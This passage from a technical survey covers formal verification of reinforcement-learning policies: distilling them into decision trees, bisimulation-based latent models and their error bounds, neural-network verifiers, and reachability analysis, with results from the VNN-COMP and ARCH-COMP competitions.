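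How much reward is lost depends on how well a tree can approximate the expert's behaviour. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when the approximation is bad, the distilled policy performs badly. For example, a tree that compares one number at a time can only approximate a diagonal boundary, such as "brake if speed exceeds distance", with a staircase. VIPER also does not find the best tree for a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but that the trade-off between size and performance could still be improved.

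A decision tree copied from a network becomes harder to inspect as it grows, which weakens the reason for making the copy. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent receives 50 numbers, and its tree has about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can follow any single decision but won't read the whole tree. The paper measures the quality of the copy as the share of 20,000 held-out examples on which the tree and network agree. This measure is useful, but it gives a harmless disagreement the same weight as a dangerous one.

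Programs in a richer language could be more compact than trees, but Bastani and colleagues wrote in the VIPER paper that neural networks at the time still outperformed policies produced by program synthesis, even on cart-pole.

### Learning a model of the environment as well

A proof about whole runs needs a model of the environment as well as a readable policy. Without such a model, the researchers could not prove anything about winning at Atari Pong. If nobody can write the model down, an alternative is to learn one from data and make it small enough for a model checker. In such a latent model, many real states share one representation.

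Bisimulation is the standard criterion for deciding which states may share a representation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "safe" or "unsafe") and if each action yields the same reward from both and has the same probability of reaching each group of bisimilar states. No sequence of actions can then reveal which of the two states the agent started from.

In the corridor, the states 3.2 m and 3.7 m from the wall are bisimilar because driving forward earns one point from either, and each allows exactly two safe moves. The same holds for any two distances with the same whole number of metres. If the robot starts less than 10 m from the wall, the infinitely many distances reduce to nine safe states and one unsafe state, so a model checker can check every one.

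But the robot's original policy can't be used in the latent model. Even with a perfect sensor, it would move at 2.7 m and stand still at 2.2 m, although the model maps both distances to the same state. A policy for this model has to choose one action for both, so here too a distilled policy has to replace the original.

Exact bisimulation is fragile. If a move covers 1.001 m instead of 1 m, the grouped states are no longer bisimilar. Researchers therefore use a distance between states that is zero for bisimilar states and small for states that behave almost alike.

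### From small losses to a bound

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) measures the quality of a latent model with two averages over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment.

- The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the reward the latent model predicts.
- The transition loss L_P compares two distributions over the next latent state, one from the real environment and one from the latent model. It is the average of the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of latent states, so it lies between 0 and 1.

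Suppose the property concerns reaching certain states, such as a crash. The value of a state is then the discounted probability of the event, in which an event t steps away counts γᵗ. A model checker can compute this value in the latent model, and the bound limits how far it is from the truth:

average of |real value − latent value| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

The bound assumes that the latent model has finitely many states and that the encoder, which assigns each real state to a latent one, never merges states with different labels. The environment must also be ergodic, meaning that the share of time the agent spends in each state settles to a fixed value regardless of where it started. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this. Rewards must lie between −½ and ½, which rescaling can usually ensure.

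The bound on the average gap Δ follows from looking one step ahead. The latent model may predict the wrong next state, which adds at most L_P to the gap on average because values lie between 0 and 1. The values from the next state onwards may also differ, again by Δ on average, because in the long run the next states have the same distribution as the current ones. Both effects are one step away, so γ multiplies them. This gives Δ ≤ γ(L_P + Δ), and solving for Δ gives the bound.

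With γ = 0.99 and a transition loss of 0.001, the average gap is at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.099. A latent model with an error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore misestimate the probability of a crash by almost ten percentage points. Guaranteeing an average gap below 0.01 requires a transition loss of about 0.0001.

For ordinary rewards, the gap is at most (L_R + γK·L_P) / (1 − γ), where K limits how much the latent values can vary. At γ = 0.99, K is at most 50. If the losses L_R and L_P are both 0.001, the gap is at most about 5, where returns can range from −50 to 50.

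### Measuring the losses

The real transition probabilities are unknown, so the losses must be estimated from samples. Delgrange and colleagues give a PAC guarantee that log(4/δ) / 2η² steps are enough to get within η with confidence 1 − δ. For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, that is about 33,400 steps. But when γ is 0.99, the bound multiplies any error in the transition loss by 99, so keeping the sampling error from adding more than 0.01 to the final gap takes about 330 million steps by the same formula. The inequality behind the guarantee is also meant for independent samples, and successive steps of a single run are not independent.

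Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the estimate measures an upper limit on the transition loss instead of the loss itself. Each sample contributes one minus the probability that the latent model gave to the observed outcome. If the environment tosses a fair coin and the model gives each side a probability of 0.5, every sample contributes 0.5 even though the transition loss is zero.

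### Experiments with Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs

The 2021 method learns the latent model with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. Training often went wrong because the encoder tended to assign every state to the same code. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces this autoencoder with one whose training objective directly includes the reward and transition losses. The new method distilled policies up to ten times faster, and these policies matched the originals in reward on five standard control tasks. The researchers found it laborious to distil policies that were very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

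They then computed, for each latent model, the discounted probability that the agent fails before the episode ends. The table gives these values together with the transition losses that Delgrange and colleagues report. The last column gives the value of the bound for those losses at γ = 0.99, the discount factor they used.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Computed failure value | Bound on the average gap |
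|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 37.9 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or 64 gives no information. Even for LunarLander, the best case, the bound drops below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.88, and then events a few dozen steps away have little weight. The true losses may be well below the estimates, for the reason just given, but nobody has shown that they are small enough.

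The failure values are therefore exact for the latent models, but the evidence that they hold in the real tasks is empirical. For LunarLander this evidence is fairly good, since the return predicted by the latent model was within 0.04 of the return measured in the environment. For CartPole the difference was 3.7. The failure values are also discounted, so a 24% chance of falling at step 200 would produce the same value of 0.032 as a 3.2% chance of falling at once.

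### States the average leaves out

Even a small bound on the transition loss would limit only the model's average error. A loss of 0.001 could mean that the model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is completely wrong in states where the agent spends 0.1% of its time and perfect in all others. The second possibility is more worrying because crashes tend to begin in unusual states.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If two real states share a latent state, their values differ by at most the average bound multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s. If the agent spends 0.1% of its time in each of the two states, the factor is 2,000, and the average bound of 0.099 from the example becomes 198.

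The same problem arises even when we ask only how likely a run is to fail from its starting state. If every run lasts 200 steps and begins in the same state, which the agent never revisits, that state accounts for 0.5% of all steps. The average bound then limits the gap at the start to 200 × 0.099, or about 20.

An attacker can use false observations to drive the agent into states it would otherwise rarely reach, where the average bound gives no protection.

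### When the input is an image

For a robot that steers by camera, the set X of valid inputs is hard to specify. A grey-scale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Verifying the policy on all combinations would be pointless, because the policy would almost certainly fail on pictures that no camera will take. Verifying it only on small neighbourhoods of recorded pictures leaves out all the inputs between those neighbourhoods.

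For Pong, VIPER keeps images out of the proof by giving its decision tree seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems. The guarantee holds only if another program has extracted the numbers correctly.

A generative model, here a network that turns a few numbers into a realistic picture, can supply the missing description of X. For the corridor robot, the inputs could be the distance d and four other numbers for things like lighting and dirt on the lens. Connecting this network's output to the policy's input gives a single network with five inputs. "All pictures of a wall between 1 and 2 m away" then becomes a box in five dimensions, and a neural network verifier can in principle check that the robot stands still everywhere in it.

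The proof then covers the pictures that the generator can produce, which differ slightly from those the camera takes. To narrow the gap, the engineer can prove the property for every generated picture and for all pictures within a small distance of it. The engineer can then take fresh photographs and test whether each lies within that distance of a generated picture showing the same d. As with clean test runs, if 299 random photographs all pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% fall outside the proof, but this test doesn't cover a sticker that an attacker puts on the wall. Visual realism may also hide errors about causes and physics, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works.

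Another approach is to train an encoder to discard irrelevant details in the picture. Bisimulation gives a criterion for this by treating two pictures as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards and successors, as they do when only the wallpaper differs. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, trained encoders on this principle while hiding random blocks of each video. Their agents scored higher than earlier ones on control tasks with distracting backgrounds, but these test results don't provide a formal guarantee.

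An encoder of this kind can also discard too much. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If the reward counts only metres driven, the encoder may leave out a person standing at the edge of the picture. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this for labelled hazards by reserving part of the latent state for the labels, so the encoder can never merge a safe state with an unsafe one. But they assume that the true labels are known, and with a camera, working out whether the scene is safe is usually the hardest part of the problem.

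### World models built for verification

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. Several research groups train agents largely inside such models, and it would be convenient if a verifier could use the same models. Delgrange's 2026 paper sets out a programme for building world models that serve both purposes. It appeared in a conference track for new ideas and reports no experiments.

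Some of its ingredients already exist. One is latent models with a measured error, although Delgrange himself calls current error estimates conservative and often static, meaning that they assume a fixed distribution of data while the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Another is safe policy improvement, which considers every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is provably better in all of them. This works for small environments with fixed data. Researchers have extended the theory to deep networks, but according to Delgrange, no practical algorithm yet uses the learned model to choose actions.

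The rest is a plan in which the agent would update its error estimates as it learns, separately for different parts of the environment, and the verifier would withhold its certificate wherever the estimate is too poor. This would address the problem of rare states if someone finds an estimator that is reliable where there is little data.

The paper proposes that, for situations the agent has never encountered, a language model write a small program describing the new surroundings in the input language of a probabilistic model checker. The model checker would test the program against the specification and return any counterexample, and the language model would revise its program or plan. Each round would end with a policy that the agent tries in order to collect more data.

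Model checkers can already test whether a plan is safe according to the language model's program, but the loop lacks a check of the program against the world. That check has to come from the agent's own observations, and in a new environment there are few of these at first. If the language model leaves the forklifts out of its program, the model checker will report that the warehouse shortcut is free of collisions, even if forklifts use it.

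## Verifying single decisions of a neural-network policy

An engineer can prove properties of a trained network's individual decisions without copying the network into a decision tree. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues call this the most mature part of policy verification. These properties don't involve the environment, so any general neural-network verifier can check them.

### The query and its three answers

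A query is the question of whether some input x in X has an output f(x) in Y, the set of unsafe outputs. This is the verification problem of Liu and colleagues, except that their Y contains the permitted outputs. It helps to check which meaning a paper uses, because the 2026 survey defines Y as the unsafe outputs but uses it for the safe ones in its worked example.

In that example, a robot scores three actions (forward, left and right) and takes the one with the highest score. It must never choose forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading within the noise limit of the true one, and Y contains every output in which forward has the highest score. An extra layer can reduce the three scores to one number, the score for forward minus the larger of the other two. The output is unsafe when this number is positive.

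Verifiers can rarely compute the exact set of possible outputs, so most compute a larger set R that certainly contains it. The verifier returns "holds" if R and Y do not overlap, "violated" if it has found an x in X with f(x) in Y, and "unknown" otherwise.

The survey defines this kind of method as reporting a violation exactly when R lies entirely inside Y. This condition is enough to show a violation, since every input is then unsafe, but it misses policies that are unsafe on only some of the inputs.

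### Interval bounds

The simplest way to compute R is to calculate a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. The verifier finds the largest value of a weighted sum by using the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It finds the smallest value by using the opposite limits. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

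Suppose the corridor robot must stand still at every true distance from 1 to 2 m, so Y contains the positive outputs. The table shows the limits for two sizes of sensor error.

| Quantity | Error up to 0.4 m | Error up to 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Reading x | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| x − 2 | −1.4 to 0.4 | −1.6 to 0.6 |
| max(0, x − 2) | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Output | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.1 |

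With errors of up to 0.4 m, the output is at most −0.1, so the robot never moves forward. With errors of up to 0.6 m, the output range includes positive numbers, so the bounds don't show whether the robot can move forward. Testing the largest reading shows that it can, because 2.6 gives an output of 0.1. Since R also contains negative numbers, it does not lie inside Y, and the survey's definition would miss this violation.

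### Linear bounds

The robot's interval bounds are exact because the reading enters only one neuron. If several neurons depend on the same input, interval arithmetic ignores the connection between them. Take

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x from 0 to 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2. In fact the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. An output of −1 would need x to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

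One remedy is to split the input range at x = 1. Below 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, so the result is x. Above 1, both ReLUs pass on their inputs unchanged, so the result is x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, the two halves give the true output range, 0 to 1.

This works only if the verifier keeps the formulas. Plain interval arithmetic still bounds the output on the right half between 0 and 2. Cutting that half into pieces of width w narrows the bounds to 1 − w and 1 + w, so proving that the output never exceeds 1.01 takes 100 pieces. A network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, would need ten billion pieces in total.

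Linear bound propagation keeps the formulas by storing a straight line above and a straight line below each neuron's output. A ReLU whose input z never changes sign on X is already linear. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is called unstable, and its output satisfies

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the first ReLU simply outputs x. The second has z = x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is x/2 and its lower line is α(x − 1). The whole output therefore lies between x − x/2 and x − α(x − 1). The lower limit is never below 0. The upper limit can reach 2 if α = 0, but it is always 1 if α = 1, so a good choice of slope recovers the true range without any splitting.

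Verifying a large network involves choosing many slopes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers and describes how the tools work. One method, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps that tighten the bounds.

Even the best slopes don't always give exact bounds. If x can range from −1 to 2, both ReLUs in the example are unstable, and the tightest linear bounds on the output are −1/3 and 4/3. Splitting at x = 1 again gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Below 1, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. Above 1, the output is exactly 1.

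### Exact solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Z3, which checked VIPER's trees, is one. For the corridor robot with errors of up to 0.6 m, the formula requires all of the following:

- 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 2.6 and z = x − 2
- either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z < 0 and r = 0
- r − 0.5 > 0

The case z < 0 requires −0.5 > 0, which is impossible. The case z ≥ 0 requires x > 2.5, and x = 2.6 satisfies it. If the reading x could not exceed 2.4, both cases would fail, which would prove that the robot stands still.

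Each unstable ReLU can be either active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Good solvers skip most of these. NeuralSAT, for example, uses conflict-driven clause learning. When it finds that a combination is impossible, it records which choices caused the conflict and rules out every other combination that contains them.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) expresses the either-or with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

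r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces r to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces r to be zero. The solver can then look for the largest possible output, which also gives the safety margin. For the robot with errors of up to 0.4 m, the largest output is −0.1.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities allow exactly the region between max(0, z) and the upper line from the linear bounds. MIP solvers begin with this easier problem, which becomes more accurate as l and u move closer together. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore tightens l and u by bound propagation before using MIP on smaller networks.

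### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. One can show this by building a network that encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem quickly.

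The network's inputs a, b and c range from 0 to 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The neuron max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 when "A or not B or C" is false and 0 when it is true. The network needs one such neuron for each condition, plus two neurons per variable to compute max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only if a is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that always answered quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

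The result concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all of them.

### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN won the contest in both 2025 and 2026. It combines fast bounds with the case-by-case reasoning of exact solvers, in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute linear bounds on the output for all of X. If they exclude Y, the proof is complete.
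2. Otherwise, split the problem in two. The tool can cut the range of one input, or it can pick an unstable ReLU and assume z ≥ 0 in one branch and z < 0 in the other.
3. Compute new bounds for each branch, and discard any branch whose bounds exclude Y.
4. Repeat with the remaining branches until none is left, a concrete counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The β in the name is a multiplier that the tool uses to apply a branch's assumption, such as z ≥ 0. Suppose a line L lies below the output. On the branch where z ≥ 0, the line L − βz also lies below the output for any β ≥ 0, because βz is not negative there. Where z is negative, a positive β makes the new line higher than L. This helps if L is lowest there, because the tool takes the minimum over the whole input range. The tool tunes β along with the slopes, and a graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

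Where to split depends on the network. PyRAT, another verifier, splits the input ranges of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Splitting the inputs is often practical for a policy that takes a few sensor readings, but less so for one that takes images, which have thousands of inputs.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that cuts away the parts of a branch the tool has already shown to be safe. Its developers say it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on queries about the stability of neural controllers.

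### Results on reinforcement learning policies

The 2026 survey compares verifiers on fully connected ReLU policies for four tasks. ACAS Xu gives pilots turning advice to avoid collisions. CartPole and LunarLander are standard test problems, and in Dubins rejoin an aircraft must join another in formation. The verifiers check whether sensor noise can change a single decision.

Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu, but on the other three tasks bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, which also uses linear bounds, scaled well on all four tasks. Marzari and colleagues still recommend satisfiability-based solvers for debugging, where the engineer wants a concrete input that makes the policy fail.

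### Finding every unsafe input

A single counterexample doesn't show how much of X is unsafe. For the robot with sensor errors of up to 0.6 m, a verifier might return only the reading 2.6, even though every reading above 2.5 is unsafe, about 4.5% of the range from 0.4 to 2.6. An engineer who knows the whole unsafe region can collect more training data there or hand control to a backup when a reading falls inside it.

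Finding all unsafe inputs exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Researchers therefore often settle for a set of boxes or other simple shapes that covers most of the unsafe region. They measure coverage, the share of the unsafe region inside the shapes, and error, the share of the shapes' volume that is safe.

PREMAP computes shapes that provably contain only unsafe inputs, so its error is zero. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe give statistical guarantees instead. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, explain how RF-ProVe works. It samples inputs, labels them by running the network, and trains a collection of randomised decision trees on the labels. Each leaf that contains only unsafe samples becomes a candidate box. RF-ProVe then checks that the box holds at least

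n = ln δ / ln R

unsafe samples, where R here is the required share of unsafe inputs in the box and 1 − δ is the confidence. If there are too few, it draws n new samples from the box and keeps the box only if all of them are unsafe. For R = 99% and δ = 5%, n is 299, the same number as in the earlier calculation for clean test runs.

The survey gives these coverages and running times. VCAS is a system that gives aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice.

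| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100% in 6,352 s | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | – | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | – | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method but left out about 9% of the unsafe region. The two statistical methods had errors of at most 0.5%. Each method may be able to achieve higher coverage than reported, because the algorithm stops once it reaches a target set by the user. Coverage is also usually estimated from random samples, even for a method like PREMAP that proves its shapes are unsafe.

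For security, missing part of the unsafe region is worse than listing some safe inputs by mistake. If a backup takes over only inside the listed boxes, an attacker can aim for the unsafe inputs outside them, whereas a wrongly listed safe input only triggers the backup unnecessarily. If the engineer lists safe inputs instead, errors are worse than low coverage, because even an error of 0.3% lets some unsafe inputs through, while low coverage only leaves out some safe ones. To guarantee that nothing unsafe lies outside a list of unsafe inputs, the engineer needs an outer bound that contains the entire unsafe region. INVPROP computes such bounds, but according to the survey it scales poorly to large policies.

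### How large a network can be

In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample that the organisers could confirm by running the network on it.

α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. NeuralSAT, which had come second in 2025, answered 2,637 queries correctly, but another 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

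The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller and motion model for a quadrotor | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | Turning advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| LinearizeNN | Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
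| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Verification has become much faster for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a query is. Some of the VGGNet16 queries allow changes to only one of the 150,528 input values, so the verifier has very little to explore. The LSNC-ReLU queries test whether a controller is stable over a whole region of states. Their network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties within the time limit, which was under half a minute per query.

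The same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how the network represents it. The Relusplitter benchmark adds unstable ReLUs to networks without changing their outputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of the benchmark's queries, while PyRAT solved 94.

LinearizeNN joins an image generator to a controller for taxiing aircraft, leaving only four inputs: two for the aircraft's position and heading, and two for variations in the image. Nine tools solved every query, which is encouraging for policies that steer by camera, though the result covers only generated images.

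Transformers are harder to verify because they contain operations, such as attention, that ReLU methods cannot split into linear cases. Although the transformers in the contest were tiny, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier, because they removed nearly all the queries with counterexamples.

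### What a proof about one decision leaves out

A single-decision proof doesn't involve the environment, so it can't show that the permitted action is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's policy always brakes when an obstacle is within 10 m. At 90 km/h the car needs about 40 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle anyway. The mistake was driving so fast earlier, which the query did not cover.

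Conversely, a counterexample may describe a situation that never occurs. With sensor errors of up to 0.6 m, the corridor robot can break its rule only if it reaches a position between 1.9 and 2 m from the wall, and a robot that starts at 3.5 m never does. A sensor reading of 2.6 m is still a counterexample to the query, because the query does not include the starting position.

Policies with memory make this problem worse, because X must also include the internal state that summarises past observations. Only some internal states can result from a real sequence of observations, and Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods cannot determine which. The verifier may report failures that can never happen if X includes unreachable states, and the proof doesn't cover every decision the agent can face if X omits reachable ones.

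## Verifying behaviour over many steps

A proof about whole runs has to combine facts about the policy with a model of how the environment responds. With sensor errors of up to 0.4 m, the corridor robot moves only when it is more than 2.1 m from the wall. Each move covers exactly 1 m, so it ends more than 1.1 m from the wall. If the robot is at least 1 m away before a step, it is therefore at least 1 m away afterwards, and by induction the same holds for all later steps.

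### Inductive invariants

The set of states with d ≥ 1 is an inductive invariant, which means that it contains every starting state and no bad state, and that no single step leads out of it. Every run therefore stays in the set forever, so checking single steps is enough to show that no run ever reaches a bad state, however long it lasts.

The set of all safe states is often too large to be an invariant. With sensor errors of up to 0.6 m, the robot can move from 1.95 m to 0.95 m, so the safe set d ≥ 1 is no longer an invariant. But if the robot always starts at 3.5 m, the smaller set of distances 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 m is an invariant. At 1.5 m the sensor reading is at most 2.1 m, so the robot stays there.

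For a car following another, the invariant has to include speed. "The gap to the car ahead is positive" is not inductive, because a car 1 m behind and closing at 20 m/s satisfies this condition but will crash whatever it does. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed and the brakes can reduce the closing speed v by 5 m/s every second, the following car needs v²/10 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, or 40 m at 20 m/s. A suitable invariant is that the gap exceeds this distance.

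*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses invariants to extend proofs about single decisions to unlimited time. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule stating which actions are permitted in each state. It requires an existing proof that every controller obeying the rule is safe. For the car, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only if enough room will remain to brake later. A neural-network verifier then checks whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. If it does, the proof about the envelope also covers the network.

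Most neural-network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot directly handle the square in v²/10. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines, run an ordinary verifier, and then do an exact check of the regions where the result is uncertain.

They applied the method to eight networks from VCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system, for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Each network handles one previous advisory. The proof succeeded for two networks, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case the system told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two proofs do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and both networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft could climb or descend. In a separate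 study, a network that steered an airship through gusts of wind did very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space.

### Reachability analysis

Without an invariant or an envelope, a verifier can use reachability analysis to calculate which states the system might reach. It encloses all possible starting states in a simple shape, such as a box. It then encloses the actions the policy might take from those states, uses the dynamics to enclose the possible next states, and repeats. If no enclosure includes an unsafe state before the time limit, the safety property holds up to that limit.

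Suppose the corridor robot starts between 3 and 3.5 m from the wall, again with sensor errors of up to 0.4 m. Every reading is at least 2.6 m, so the robot moves and ends between 2 and 2.5 m away. The next reading lies between 1.6 and 2.9 m, so the robot may or may not move. A crude verifier that subtracts either 0 or 1 m from the whole range gets 1 to 2.5 m. Readings from this range still go up to 2.9 m, so the verifier subtracts again and gets 0 to 2.5 m. It therefore reports a possible collision, although the real robot never moves from 2.1 m or less.

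Splitting the range at 2.1 m removes the false alarm. When the robot is between 2 and 2.1 m away, it stands still. When it is between 2.1 and 2.5 m away, it either stays where it is or moves to between 1.1 and 1.5 m away. All these distances lie between 1.1 and 2.5 m, and repeating the calculation from that range gives the same range. The range is therefore an inductive invariant, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

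The enclosure usually keeps growing. Suppose a drone is x metres above its target height and would drift to 1.1x by the next step, but its policy corrects by 0.3x. The true error is then 0.8x, so it shrinks by 20% at each step. A verifier that encloses the drift and the correction separately does not account for the correction offsetting part of the drift. It adds their widths, so the enclosure becomes 1.4 times as wide at each step. If the possible heights initially span 10 cm, they span about 1 cm after ten steps, but the enclosure spans almost 3 m.

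Better tools keep formulas that connect the action to the state, as linear bound propagation does within a network. They still have to approximate curved functions, and each step inherits the error from the previous one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes closed-loop verifiers as limited to finite horizons for this reason. Splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces reduces the error, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a short range. But the number of pieces multiplies with each state variable, so halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces.

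### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for this kind of analysis. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 tasks with neural-network controllers. The table shows how long three of the tools took to find a proof for some of these tasks.

| Task | Time covered by the property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
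|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Bringing a quadrotor to its target height | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

CROWN-Reach, which extends the α,β-CROWN verifier, split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

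The navigation task shows how much training can affect verification. Both controllers were trained with reinforcement learning and have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but only one was trained robustly, with each update accounting for a set of possible states instead of a single point. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the other, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. An engineer who plans to verify a policy should probably consider verification when choosing the training method.

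No tool solved the spacecraft docking task as specified. In this task, another controller trained by reinforcement learning must keep within a speed limit for 40 seconds, and the limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed bounds on the reachable states grew too wide for a proof. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting speeds was halved. On CartPole, where the policy acts 50 times a second, CORA completed a proof for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified. With four state variables, those ranges cover about 2.6% of the intended volume of starting states.

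Verification results also depend on the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, found a violation, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Both results can be right because they concern different environments.

None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, and no property covers more than 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, although JuliaReach was several times faster on some of them.

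### Probabilistic model checking

Reachability analysis treats every possible state alike, however unlikely. If the environment has finitely many states and known probabilities, a model checker can instead compute the exact chance of failure. Once the policy is fixed, nothing remains to be chosen, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has only a probability for each next state:

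P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

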